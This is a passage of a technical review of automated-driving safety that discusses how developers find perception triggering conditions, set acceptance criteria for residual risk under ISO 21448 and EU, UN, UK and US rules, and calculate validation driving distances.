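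For motorways, the paper treats four layers as dominant: lane geometry, traffic rules, other vehicles and high-speed conditions. Combining emergency braking with these layers produces a scenario with a stopped truck in the rain, but none with a fallen sofa. The sofa might belong under temporary changes, which is not one of the four layers. The paper, written by employees of the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, describes its taxonomy as illustrative and incomplete, so this is not evidence about Torc's trucks. It does show how a sensible summary of the ODD can exclude the sofa before the search begins.

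### Learning from perception errors

Adee proposes to start from recorded errors instead, using a *Bayesian network*. This is a diagram in which arrows connect conditions to their effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. Experts draw the arrows, and the data supply the probabilities by simple counting:

*P*(miss | condition) ≈ missed cars under the condition / all cars under the condition

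For example, if the detector missed 120 of 200 largely hidden cars, the network would record a 60% chance of missing such a car.

In the thesis, a test vehicle with four roof-mounted lidars collected data, mostly on European motorways, and a neural network detected other cars. Two lidar experts and two safety researchers helped select the conditions. They assumed that whether the network missed a car would depend directly on one object hiding another, part of the car lying outside the field of view, and reflections from the road. Weather and light were assumed to act through reflections. The data clearly supported only the effect of hidden cars. Reflections made little difference, and too few cars were partly outside the field of view to judge that effect.

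Adee then used the network to look for conditions that the experts had left out. Adee trained the network on 80% of the data and used it to calculate the probability of each outcome in the remaining 20%. Adee flagged a scene if more than 5% of its outcomes were as unlikely as the least likely 5% in the training data. Experts then looked for an explanation in the flagged scenes. For missed cars, they saw a possible new triggering condition in slightly more than half of the scenes and attributed the rest to chance.

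The experts' suggestions included dense traffic, unusual vehicle dimensions, roadworks and cars loaded on a trailer. Adee tested some of them by adding them to the network and checking whether it flagged fewer scenes. Adding traffic density cut the number by about 25% for missed cars and 50% for hidden cars, so the experts accepted it. Adding whether a car was parked or moving made the result 29% worse, so they rejected it. Road type remained undecided because the data contained 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from urban roads.

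Traffic density also affected the estimates for hidden cars, since dense traffic both hides cars and makes misses more common in other ways. After Adee corrected for traffic, the estimated chance of missing a largely hidden car in one patch of road to the side of the vehicle rose from 79% to 95%. Under Adee's example limit of 80%, a developer would have accepted the first estimate and rejected the second.

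This result is real but modest for unknown hazards, because any developer already knows that traffic can be dense. The network showed only that density mattered more than the experts had assumed. Cars on a trailer are much more like the fallen sofa, since both are ordinary things in unusual places. Adee could not test this condition because nobody had labelled it in the data.

The study's method would be even less likely to reveal the sofa, because it counted a miss only when the detector failed to report a car that people had labelled. An unlabelled sofa would not count as a miss, even if the detector failed to detect it every time. To find such objects, a developer would have to label every solid object in the lane or compare the detector's output with that of a separate sensor. Adee also concedes that data from the same place and time make the results look more accurate than they are.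 This problem applies to a random split of the same drives.

### Searching in simulation

Simulation lets developers test dangerous scenes without putting anyone at risk. They define a range of scenarios, such as a sofa 20 to 150 metres away, at any angle and in any light, and software searches that range for cases in which the car performs badly. A random search samples scenes from the range. An evolutionary search keeps the scenes in which the car came closest to a collision, changes them slightly and tests them again. Engineers then have to group and explain the failures to identify the triggering conditions.

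*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses language models to direct the search for edge cases. One model takes the requirements and descriptions of the system and its surroundings as input and generates a scenario. A second, independent model critiques it, and the program runs the refined version in simulation. If the scores indicate an edge case, the program creates similar scenarios; otherwise it tries something new. Finally, it groups the scenarios by their scores and descriptions to identify likely triggering conditions. Hodge and colleagues report that their method found more edge cases and hazards in simulation than baseline methods. The whole system runs on a laptop, so small companies could use it.

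A language model is trained on text about far more objects than an engineering team is likely to list in a hand-made ontology, so the model may well suggest hazards the team might miss, such as a sofa falling off a truck. But the scenarios in this study specify obstacles, waypoints and goals, which test how a vehicle navigates around objects more than whether it recognizes them.

To test recognition, the simulator needs a realistic sofa and realistic sensors. Hodge and colleagues mention another system that turns written ODD descriptions into simulations, though people may have to compensate for objects the simulator lacks. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues warn that accurate sensor models are very complex to develop and need a lot of computing power. If the simulator skips the sensors and gives the planner a perfect list of objects, the car will brake for every sofa and the search will find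 no failures.

### Limits that change with the manoeuvre

A condition that makes perception fail in one situation may be harmless in another. Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA tested this in *When and How Severely* (2026) on Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters. It is a vision-language-action model, a recent type that turns camera images into a planned path and a short written explanation. The researchers applied eight disturbances to each of 1,996 recorded driving clips: four levels of random pixel noise, two levels of fog, darkening, and brightening. This gave 15,968 pairs of clip and disturbance.

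They set the noise limit at the highest level for which the average error of the planned path stayed within 15% of its value on clean images. For all clips together, the limit was 50. By manoeuvre, it ranged from 30 to 70, the highest level tested:

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Noise limit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving slightly right within the lane | 7 | 30 | 30–70 |
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 50 | 10–70 |
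| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30–70 |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30–70 |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50–70 |
| Stopping at a signal | 302 | 70 | 50–70 |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 | 50–70 |

The intervals overlap so much that the differences between manoeuvres are only suggestive. When the clips were repeatedly resampled, the limit for stopping at a signal was 70 in just 56% of the samples. The result for moving slightly right comes from only seven clips, so it is very weak evidence.

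The study's finding about severity is more useful. Noise often changed the model's written explanation. Among these cases, the planned path deviated very far from the one planned on clean images in 11.8% of those for stopping at a signal, but only 2.9% of those for keeping the lane, although stopping had the looser noise limit. A developer who recorded only when performance starts to decline would miss this difference. The study did not record collisions, so a large deviation is a stand-in for danger. An average can also hide a rare failure. If the model drove into a sofa in one clip out of 300, the average error might barely change.

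*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on lidar object detection, points out that ISO 21448 uses performance targets for parts of a system without defining the term. It also finds that none of the earlier work it reviews examined whether a target met under one triggering condition is met under another. A detection rate measured in rain may therefore be a poor guide to detection in fog, and neither rate is much help in predicting whether the lidar will detect an unusual object such as a sofa.

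### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification that ISO published in December 2024, complements ISO 21448. It covers the development and use of machine-learned and other AI components in road vehicles, including their training data. According to Hodge and colleagues, it requires developers to generate artificial edge cases to find gaps in the data and the model, and to test how well the model performs on inputs beyond its training examples. It leaves the choice of method to the developer.

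In the sofa example, an engineer working under clause 7 might ask whether the car would brake for furniture. ISO/PAS 8800 gives the team that trains the network a reason to check whether the data set contains furniture and to add images of sofas on asphalt if it does not, although someone still has to decide that furniture belongs in the data.

The specification may also bring more components into safety analysis. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The lowest rating, QM (quality management), brings no specific safety requirements, so some companies exclude QM components from safety analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake for AI.

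In an example from employees of the chip company Qualcomm, a level 2 system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, but its perception software wrongly judges a road suitable and the system switches on. The hazard gets a QM (quality management) rating under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible. But the developer cannot dismiss it under ISO 21448, because it could injure someone and drivers cannot always control it. The Qualcomm employees trace the hazard through a cause tree to a hidden problem in what the network has learned. They assumed for the sake of the example that the risk was too high, so the example shows how such a hazard can be overlooked but not how often this happens. A network's failure to recognize fallen cargo could be overlooked in the same way if the company relied on a QM rating.

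### Can the list be complete?

ISO 21448 suggests many methods for finding triggering conditions but, as Adee notes, gives no argument that they are exhaustive. In the thesis, Adee proposes that experts stop when few unexplained scenes remain, but acknowledges that the network may still lack an important condition at that point.

The number of combinations alone makes a complete search impractical. With 100 conditions, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues considered one condition at a time in their first round, which makes it easier to tell what caused a hazard but cannot reveal hazards that require two conditions together. Testing every pair could help reveal a hazard from a sofa that is both black and low, but only if both conditions are on the list.

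A developer could at least measure how good its list of triggering conditions was. It would save the list on the day of release, record the conditions behind every later collision and near miss, and count how many of these events involved a listed condition. If 40 of 50 did, the analysis missed the conditions behind the other 10. The developer should also count listed conditions that the car handled safely because of an earlier design change. Otherwise, the count would omit the analysis's successes.

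None of these studies made this comparison. Adee tested on a random part of the same data, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues relied on expert judgement, Hodge and colleagues worked in simulation, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj added artificial disturbances to recorded clips. There is good evidence that these methods can find triggering conditions, but very little evidence about what share of the important ones they find.

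They also share a limit, because each can only recombine concepts that someone supplied or that the data contain. FMEA and STPA depend on what engineers know, an ontology on its vocabulary, a Bayesian network on its labels, and a simulator on the objects it includes. A language model draws on many more concepts, but these too come from its training data. For example, Adee recalls that Volvo's detection system for large animals could not recognize kangaroos because of the way they move. The developers had considered animals on the road but had apparently overlooked hopping.

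This limit is less severe for a broad concept such as "any solid object", because a braking requirement based on it does not need a complete list of such objects. The developer still has to choose what to test to find out which solid objects the sensors miss and which harmless things they mistake for solid objects.

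## When does residual risk count as acceptable?

A search for triggering conditions will miss some, so an automated car goes on sale with some risk from the conditions that nobody found. ISO 21448 leaves the developer to decide how much of this risk is acceptable. Under clause 6.5, the developer sets a separate *acceptance criterion* for each hazardous behaviour. This is the level at which the remaining risk no longer counts as unreasonable, often given as a rate per kilometre or hour. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard lists four rationales for choosing a criterion, permits others and tells developers to take account of relevant laws.

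An annex to the standard covers the opposite failure to the sofa example, in which an emergency braking system brakes a car unnecessarily and the car behind hits it. Unneeded braking must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To find the limit, the developer divides the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of such collisions. With invented figures of 500 billion kilometres and 100,000 collisions, the limit is one unneeded braking in 5 million kilometres, and a safety factor of two makes it one in 10 million. Betschinske and colleagues note that this criterion is strict because not every unneeded braking leads to a collision, but lenient because such systems cannot prevent every rear-end collision that people cause.

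Separate criteria can also conflict, since a change that helps the car detect more sofas on the road will probably also make it brake unnecessarily more often.

### What the four rationales would demand

The *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) principle requires the developer to keep reducing a risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. Suppose a denser lidar adds €200 to the cost of each of 100,000 cars, or €20 million, and would prevent four deaths from collisions with fallen cargo. At €5 million per death prevented, the developer would probably have to fit it. If the lidar would prevent only one death for every ten such fleets, the cost would be €200 million per death prevented, and the developer could probably refuse. The estimate of deaths prevented is the weak part of this calculation because it depends on how often the cars meet objects that nobody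 has listed. Cheap measures are easier to justify because they are worth their cost on almost any estimate.

*Minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM) starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15. In the usual figures, which come from European railway engineering, this rate is about 2 in 10,000 a year, and a new technical system may add at most a twentieth of it, or 1 in 100,000. For someone who spends 500 hours a year in an automated car, the added risk of death could then be at most 2 in 100 million per hour. That limit covers everything the car might do wrong, of which hitting a sofa is a small part, and it does not depend on how often human drivers hit sofas.

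Under a *positive risk balance* (PRB), the car has to prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths over a certain distance, two of them by hitting objects in the lane, and automated cars would cause 40, ten of them by hitting such objects. The overall balance is positive, although the automated cars cause five times as many deaths by hitting objects in the lane. To rule this out, the developer would have to calculate a separate balance for these collisions.

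The fourth rationale requires a new system to be *at least as good as an existing one*. The standard uses two French names for it, GAME and GAMAB. Betschinske and colleagues associate GAME with accident statistics from the target market and GAMAB with the criteria of comparable established systems. The choice of benchmark matters at least as much as the choice of rationale. If the existing system is a robotaxi that also has no class for furniture, the new car can match it and still hit the sofa. If it is a taxi with an alert driver, the requirement is much harder to meet.

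### What regulators set

The European Union has the most detailed public rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles such as shuttles, driverless trucks that run between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. It treats a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Its definition of "operational safety" includes hazards from missed detections in a system without faults, as in the sofa example.

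The manufacturer must define the acceptance criteria, taking into account any available accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. A footnote offers an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains that this figure is an example, not a legal limit, and that manufacturers may use other measures, such as injuries, collisions or impact energy. The guidance, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published for voluntary use, also notes that the accident data behind the figure do not separate careful drivers from the rest, and suggests that a manufacturer could compensate by choosing a stricter limit.

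The regulation also requires the vehicle to detect and respond to obstacles such as "debris, lost cargo", and to brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions with a lost load that suddenly appears. A manufacturer would therefore struggle to argue to a European authority that furniture on a motorway was unforeseeable. However, the Commission's parameters for emergency manoeuvres cover braking vehicles, vehicles cutting in, pedestrians and cyclists, and do not specify what size of obstacle the car must be able to avoid or at what distance.

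*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since set an absolute rule for automated parking: the vehicle must avoid all collisions with obstacles in its path. This is feasible because the vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h, and from that speed it can stop in about 6 metres with firm braking. However, the test for an object in the vehicle's path uses the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, as specified by the manufacturer, so a system could pass without being tested on furniture. The amendment left the indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ unchanged.

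The United Nations rules of June 2026 also use a human benchmark. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), by the Emirates news agency WAM, reports the responsible UN body as saying that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the January draft as built around the safety case, with no single decisive performance figure. When regulators discussed the drafts in March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that they relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on the website GlobalAutoRegs.

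In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles. These must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as *careful and competent* human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without such vehicles. A careful and competent driver is sober and awake, so this benchmark is stricter than one based on the average driver. Such a driver would usually notice a sofa 100 metres ahead on a clear day and stop or steer round it. It is less clear whether a car that often failed to do so could compensate by avoiding the crashes that drunk drivers cause, because the Act sets a level of safety and does not require the car to match the driver in every situation.

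The United States has no equivalent threshold for automated driving. According to Koopman and Widen, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, acts against vehicles that breach its technical standards or have a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It usually identifies a defect from a pattern of incidents and has not historically weighed the defect against the vehicle's overall record. Repeated collisions with furniture could therefore lead to a recall even if the fleet had fewer crashes than human drivers. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States voted for the new UN rules. However, it voted under an agreement that does not oblige countries to recognize one another's approvals, and the vote does not by itself make the rules American law.

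### From a rate per hour to a sofa

To compare the EU's indicative figure with risks per kilometre, a developer has to divide it by the average speed:

10⁻⁷ deaths per hour ÷ 100 km per hour = 10⁻⁹ deaths per km

A target of one death per ten million hours of driving equals one death per billion kilometres at a motorway speed of 100 km/h. Robotaxis that average 25 km/h in a city could cause four deaths over the same distance and still meet the hourly target. A developer who quotes a rate per kilometre should therefore also give the average speed.

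A limit of one death per billion kilometres covers the whole vehicle, including brake failures, software faults, misjudged gaps in traffic, pedestrians missed at night and many other hazards. The developer has to divide the permitted risk among these hazards before it can tell an engineer how reliably the car must brake for objects its perception system has no class for, such as a sofa on the road.

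Suppose a car meets such an object in its lane once in a million kilometres, and that one in 50 of the resulting collisions kills someone. These figures are invented. The share of the total that the developer assigns to this hazard then determines how many of the objects the car may hit:

| Share of the permitted risk | Deaths from unrecognized objects | Objects the car may hit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 5 billion km | 1 in 100 |
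| 5% | 1 in 20 billion km | 1 in 400 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 billion km | 1 in 2,000 |

All three rows meet the same limit for the whole vehicle, provided the other hazards stay within the rest of that limit. But their perception requirements differ by a factor of 20, and none of them follows from the law or ISO 21448.

Developers could divide the total acceptable risk according to how people die on the roads now. Alert drivers usually see a sofa in the lane, so fallen cargo would probably get a small share and therefore a demanding target. Developers could instead give larger shares to the hazards that are hardest to reduce, which may be sensible engineering but sets looser targets where the car is weakest. Even equal shares depend on how someone drew up the list of hazards. Splitting "hits an object in the lane" into "hits furniture" and "hits other objects" would give the same hazard two shares.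 A developer should also reserve part of the total for unlisted hazards, but there are no accident data from which to calculate that part.

ISO 21448 requires a separate criterion for each hazardous behaviour, but meeting every criterion does not ensure that the total risk is acceptable. If a developer accepts 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour from each of 20 behaviours, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the EU's indicative figure. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262, whose definitions of risk and safety ISO 21448 adopts, does not explicitly require developers to quantify the net risk of the whole system. UL 4600 sets no threshold for acceptable risk of its own, but it highly recommends adding up the risks.

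Ciuffo and colleagues describe combining the risks from all scenarios into one global figure and comparing it with a threshold, but they warn that simply adding up the risks from functional insufficiencies can lead to wrong conclusions, because these insufficiencies tend to matter under rare conditions. They do allow the limit for a single hazard to be divided between sensors. If the car hits an object only when the camera and the lidar both miss it, a limit of 1 in 400 could become 1 in 20 for each sensor. As with cause trees, this works only if the misses are independent.

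The EU regulation partly restricts the developer's freedom to divide the total. It requires an overall target and evidence that, in each safety-relevant scenario, the risk is no higher than for manually driven vehicles. Good performance in traffic jams therefore cannot offset poor performance with lost cargo. However, the manufacturer has to decide how broad a scenario is. If "stationary object in the lane" is one scenario, reliable braking for thousands of stalled cars can hide a failure to brake for furniture. If "sofa in the lane" is a scenario, probably nobody has the data for a comparison, since accident records include the sofas that drivers hit but not those they avoided. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently detailed data may not exist, and accept expert judgement when it doesn't.

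### What an average can hide

Koopman and Widen object to treating safety mainly as reducing net risk. They imagine an automated driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If there were previously 80 deaths among people in vehicles and 20 among pedestrians, there would now be 10 and 40. Pedestrians, who did not choose to ride in the cars, would be in twice as much danger. A smaller change could also double the danger to firefighters and police officers working at roadside crash scenes.

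The sofa could shift risk in similar ways. A car that swerves around it protects its passengers but may endanger a motorcyclist in the next lane. A car that recognizes neither the sofa nor the person dragging it off the road mostly endangers that person. A figure for deaths per hour does not distinguish these deaths from any others.

Judging risk by an average can also mean accepting conduct that would count as negligent in a human driver. Koopman and Widen return to the system programmed to roll through stop signs. Even if a study found that this reduced rear-end collisions by more than it increased other crashes, many people would still consider the risk unreasonable, because the company had designed the car to break traffic law. If such a car hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, the company could face a claim for negligent driving, whatever the overall safety record.

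Some harms don't appear in crash statistics. A robotaxi that stops safely for a sofa and then stays in the lane may block an ambulance without having a collision. Emergency crews in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Koopman and Widen say that nobody definitively showed that any case harmed a person, but the cars delayed and distracted crews. Eleven of the 74 cases occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with many emergency calls.

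Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining safety as meeting a set of *safety constraints*, which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or other aspects of the system. The stakeholders include people outside the company whom a loss might affect. A *loss* would include injury, damage, and harm to society, such as a blocked fire engine. *Risk* would include patterns of losses and their importance to those affected, so several minor incidents in one district could count for more than their sum. A system would be acceptable once a safety case showed that it met all the constraints. These could include numerical limits, such as a positive risk balance or a cap on net risk, but a good result on one constraint could not make up for violating another.

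### Why numbers are still needed

A list of constraints can leave open how often some of them may be violated. "The car must not hit solid objects in its lane" is a reasonable rule, but no car with real sensors can obey it every time at 100 km/h, so someone has to decide whether one miss in 100 is tolerable or one in 2,000. Similarly, a fleet could guarantee never to delay emergency crews only by not operating, so that constraint needs a permitted frequency or duration of delays.

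Ciuffo and colleagues support estimating residual risk under the EU regulation because some collisions may be unavoidable, and the authority has to check that these do not expose road users to more risk than before. Estimates for individual scenarios also help the authority see where the risk is highest and where the manufacturer needs further measures. Without them, a company could spend heavily on a rare but memorable hazard like the sofa and neglect a more common one.

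Koopman and Widen's examples are a much stronger argument against using a single average than against using numbers at all. A regulator could set separate limits for deaths among pedestrians, motorcyclists and roadside workers, which would expose the shift in their example. Negligent driving is harder to address this way and seems to need a plain rule. The EU already combines the two approaches to some extent. Alongside the requirement on overall risk, it requires automated vehicles to obey traffic rules and respond to emergency vehicles, and it forbids designs that prioritize the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside.

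Separate limits are harder to verify by driving, because each covers fewer events. If roadside workers account for one in 100 of the deaths that the EU's indicative figure would permit, their limit at motorway speed is one death in 100 billion kilometres. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 100,000 kilometres a year, would take a century to cover that distance.

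## How much driving would show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough?

To show with 95% confidence that an automated car causes a certain harm at most once per 100 million kilometres on average, a developer has to drive about 300 million kilometres without the harm occurring. Driving 100 million kilometres is not enough, because a car exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of driving that far without causing the harm.

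Clause 11 of ISO 21448 covers this kind of evidence. In Betschinske and colleagues' summary, the developer's results must show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. The standard's table of contents lists two outputs of this work: validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, describes the aim as a sufficiently low chance of meeting further unknown and unsafe scenarios.

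Ordinary driving on public roads is the natural source of evidence about the risk from unknown scenarios, because nobody has to list the conditions beforehand. A fleet that drives long enough will encounter sofas, mattresses and things nobody has thought of, in roughly the same proportions as customers will. The count of hazardous events therefore includes those caused by both listed and unlisted conditions. If the total is below the limit, the number caused by unlisted conditions must be too, so the developer doesn't have to work out how many scenarios area 3 contains.

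The distance to drive is one kind of *validation target*, which ISO 21448 defines as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". Another of its examples is an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) also describes the target as an amount of testing, in hours or representative miles. Developers can avoid such figures. Betschinske and colleagues derive theirs mostly from annexes that are not binding, and Putze and colleagues found that clauses 6, 7 and 9 allow a purely qualitative evaluation of risk. But a developer that has set a limit per kilometre needs a number to compare with it.

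### From a limit to a distance

Let *A* be the accepted rate, here one harm per 100 million kilometres, and *d* the test distance. Divide the distance into *n* stretches so short that each contains at most one event. For a car exactly at the limit, the chance of an event in one stretch is *A·d/n*. If the stretches are independent, the chance of no event in the whole test is

(1 − *A·d/n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−*A·d*) as the stretches get shorter.

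This is the zero-event case of the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of any number of events that happen independently at a constant average rate. The developer then chooses α, the highest tolerable chance that a car at the limit passes by luck. Setting e^(−*A·d*) equal to α and solving for the distance gives

*d* = −ln(α) / *A*

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, hence the 300 million kilometres. If the developer decides in advance to tolerate one event, the chances of zero and one event together must not exceed α:

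e^(−*A·d*) · (1 + *A·d*) ≤ α

The distances for a limit of one harm per 100 million kilometres are:

| Confidence | No event allowed | One event allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 100 million km | 215 million km |
| 95% | 300 million km | 474 million km |
| 99% | 460 million km | 664 million km |

The longer test with one event allowed can still be the better choice, because the zero-event test rejects many cars that are safer than the limit. At 95% confidence, a car twice as safe as the limit passes the zero-event test only 22% of the time, and a car ten times as safe passes 74% of the time. With one event allowed, these chances rise to 31% and 92%. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore has to build a car that is much safer than the limit, or drive further.

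A car worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If 20 companies each tested a car slightly worse than the limit, on average one would pass. A pass therefore doesn't mean that the car has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

In the standard's version of the formula, α stands for the confidence, but Betschinske and colleagues use it, as above, for the chance of a lucky pass. An engineer who confused the two and put 0.95 into their version would get a distance of 5 million kilometres instead of 300 million.

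ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, its example uses 67%, and raising this to 99% multiplies the test distance by 4.6. The formula gives a factor of only 4.2. A factor of 4.6 fits a starting level of 63%, at which the test distance equals the average distance between permitted events, so "67%" is probably a slip. A level of 63% or 67% is very lenient, since a car exactly at the limit would pass about one test in three.

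### The emergency braking example

Betschinske and colleagues apply the formula to unneeded braking by an emergency braking system, following the standard's annex. The acceptance criterion comes from the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers. If the limit is one unneeded braking per 10 million kilometres, as in the earlier invented figures, the developer would have to drive 30 million kilometres without one to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit.

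The annex suggests using worst-case figures: the highest estimate of the distance people drive and the lowest estimate of the number of collisions. If both estimates are uncertain by 10%, the limit becomes about 22% stricter and the test about 37 million kilometres long. Another factor adjusts for rear-end collisions that happened after a driver braked for a good reason.

A system fails a zero-event test if it brakes unnecessarily even once. Depending on how severe the event could have been, the developer has to modify the system and start again. The developer is not allowed to continue the same test to the longer distance required when one event is permitted. A car exactly at the limit passes the zero-event test 5% of the time, but it would pass about 7.6% of the time if the developer could extend the test after a single event. The test would then no longer provide the stated 95% confidence.

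Unneeded braking is easy to notice, but a missed object may not appear in the car's own log because the software never detected it. If the safety driver steers early around a sofa in the road, someone has to judge from the recordings whether the car would have braked. If the testers overlook half of such failures, they measure only half the true rate and must drive twice as far to support the same claim.

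Emergency braking is also a favourable example because the driver remains in charge and a fairly high rate of harmless false alarms can be acceptable. For a fatality limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour at 100 km/h, or one death per billion kilometres, showing with 95% confidence that the limit is met would take 3 billion kilometres of driving without a death. A thousand test cars each driving 100,000 kilometres a year would need 30 years.

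A 2024 draft of ISO/TS 5083, a related specification for automated driving, proposed much less testing. Betschinske and colleagues quote its statement that about as much road testing as for current level 2 systems "seems appropriate" for level 3. The formula does not support this, because at level 3 nobody is watching the road and a missed object is more likely to cause harm. The accepted rate of misses should therefore be lower and the test longer.

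### Counting hazardous behaviour instead of harm

The basic calculation treats every hazardous behaviour as if it caused the harm, although unneeded braking on an empty road usually hurts nobody. The annex therefore offers a way to relax the limit:

*A* = *R* · *P*(exposure | behaviour) · *P*(no control | exposure) · *P*(severity | no control)

*A* is the accepted rate of harm and *R* is the accepted rate of the hazardous behaviour. Suppose another vehicle is close behind in 50% of the cases where the car brakes unnecessarily, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 40% of those cases, and 50% of the collisions injure someone. One in ten unnecessary braking events then causes an injury. If the accepted rate is one injury per 100 million kilometres, the car may brake unnecessarily once per 10 million kilometres, and the distance needed for 95% confidence drops from 300 million to 30 million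 kilometres.

Without such a step, a developer could hardly use test drives, because safety drivers intervene to prevent the harm that the criterion limits. They usually can't prevent the car from showing the behaviour.

The saving depends entirely on the three shares, which the annex assumes are known from field data. If one unneeded braking in five causes an injury, instead of one in ten, the developer must drive 60 million kilometres. Stopping after 30 million would give only 78% confidence. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the calculation does not include the uncertainty in the shares, although they find the method otherwise ready to use.

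Putze and colleagues are more critical of the formula. They object that each share may depend on everything before it in the chain. For example, how badly a collision injures people can depend on how hard the car braked, not just on the other driver's failure to avoid it. They also point out that several behaviours can cause the same harm, so their rates have to be added up.

Their third objection, which matters most for automated cars, is that the car's own decisions can change the shares. A system that chooses motorways will meet trucks more often than one that avoids motorways, and one that works only in traffic jams nearly always has a vehicle close behind. Field data from human drivers or an earlier model may therefore give the wrong values. Putze and colleagues ask for a separate validation of each value, or at least a reason why the system doesn't affect it, and this extra work reduces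 the saving.

### Splitting the trigger from the failure

Another calculation in the annex divides the hazardous behaviour itself. A car can fail to detect an object in its lane only if there is an object. If the car meets *r* objects per kilometre and fails on each with probability *p*, it will meet *r·d* objects over a distance *d* and fail on *r·d·p* of them. Dividing by the distance gives

rate of hazardous behaviour = *r* · *p*

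The developer has to measure *r* on the road, but might now be able to measure *p* on a test track or in simulation. If the developer establishes each factor with 97.5% confidence, the combined result has at least 95% confidence, because the two chances of error add up to at most 5%. *STEAM & MoSAFE* divides acceptance criteria in a similar way, by setting an upper limit on the probability of hazardous behaviour within a set of scenarios whose frequency is known.

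If the limit is one failure per 10 million kilometres, the direct test would require 30 million kilometres. A developer who drives one million kilometres and counts 100 objects in the lane can be 97.5% confident that the true rate of such objects is no higher than about 122 per million kilometres. To meet the limit at that rate, the car may fail on at most one object in about 1,200. Showing this with the same confidence requires about 4,500 encounters without a failure.

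Staging these encounters on a track would replace 29 million kilometres of driving with 4,500 tests. Waiting for them on the road would take about 45 million kilometres of driving, more than the direct test required. The split therefore saves driving only if the developer can estimate the second factor without waiting for encounters on the road.

For unknown hazards, the track tests are also the weakest part of this method. The trigger can be as broad as "any object in the lane", so the count from the road includes objects that nobody listed in advance. But someone has to choose the objects for the track. If the 4,500 tests use tyres and cardboard boxes, they measure the failure rate for those objects only, and the developer has to assume that it applies to everything else.

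In earlier work on emergency braking, members of the Betschinske team used false collision predictions as an internal trigger. These are more frequent than unneeded braking because the system's decision logic brakes in response to only some of them. If the limit is one unneeded braking in 10 million kilometres and the logic acts on at most one false prediction in 100, the system can make up to one false prediction per 100,000 kilometres and still meet the limit. The team can check this rate much sooner. To estimate how often the logic acts, the team would need recordings from older systems and would have to show that false predictions in those recordings resemble the new system's. Betschinske and colleagues regard proof of this similarity as a missing step.

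### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues searched the literature for ways to reduce the required distance and rated ten of them. They asked whether a developer could calculate the saving, whether the method threatened the validity of the result, whether any steps were missing, and whether it worked without knowledge of the system's internal design. They stress that the ratings are their own subjective judgements. Their main reservations were:

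| Approach | How it saves driving | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Count hazardous behaviour instead of harm | It relaxes the limit | The shares may depend on one another or on the car |
| Split trigger and failure | The developer can measure each more cheaply | Figures from an older system may not apply |
| Use redundant channels | Each channel gets an easier target | The channels may fail together |
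| Lower the certainty | It reduces the confidence or safety factor | It weakens the claim |
| Test sequentially | The developer can evaluate results during the test | The error guarantees depend on a careful choice of hypotheses |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Earlier knowledge counts as evidence | There is no standard way to convert it into numbers |
| Choose difficult routes | More events happen per kilometre | Nobody has shown how to correct the bias |
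| Analyse extreme values | Near misses help predict failures | The result depends on how one measures a near miss |
| Reuse recorded drives | Old data replace new driving | The data may not match new sensors |
| Test selected scenarios | The developer skips uneventful driving | There are no agreed thresholds for coverage |

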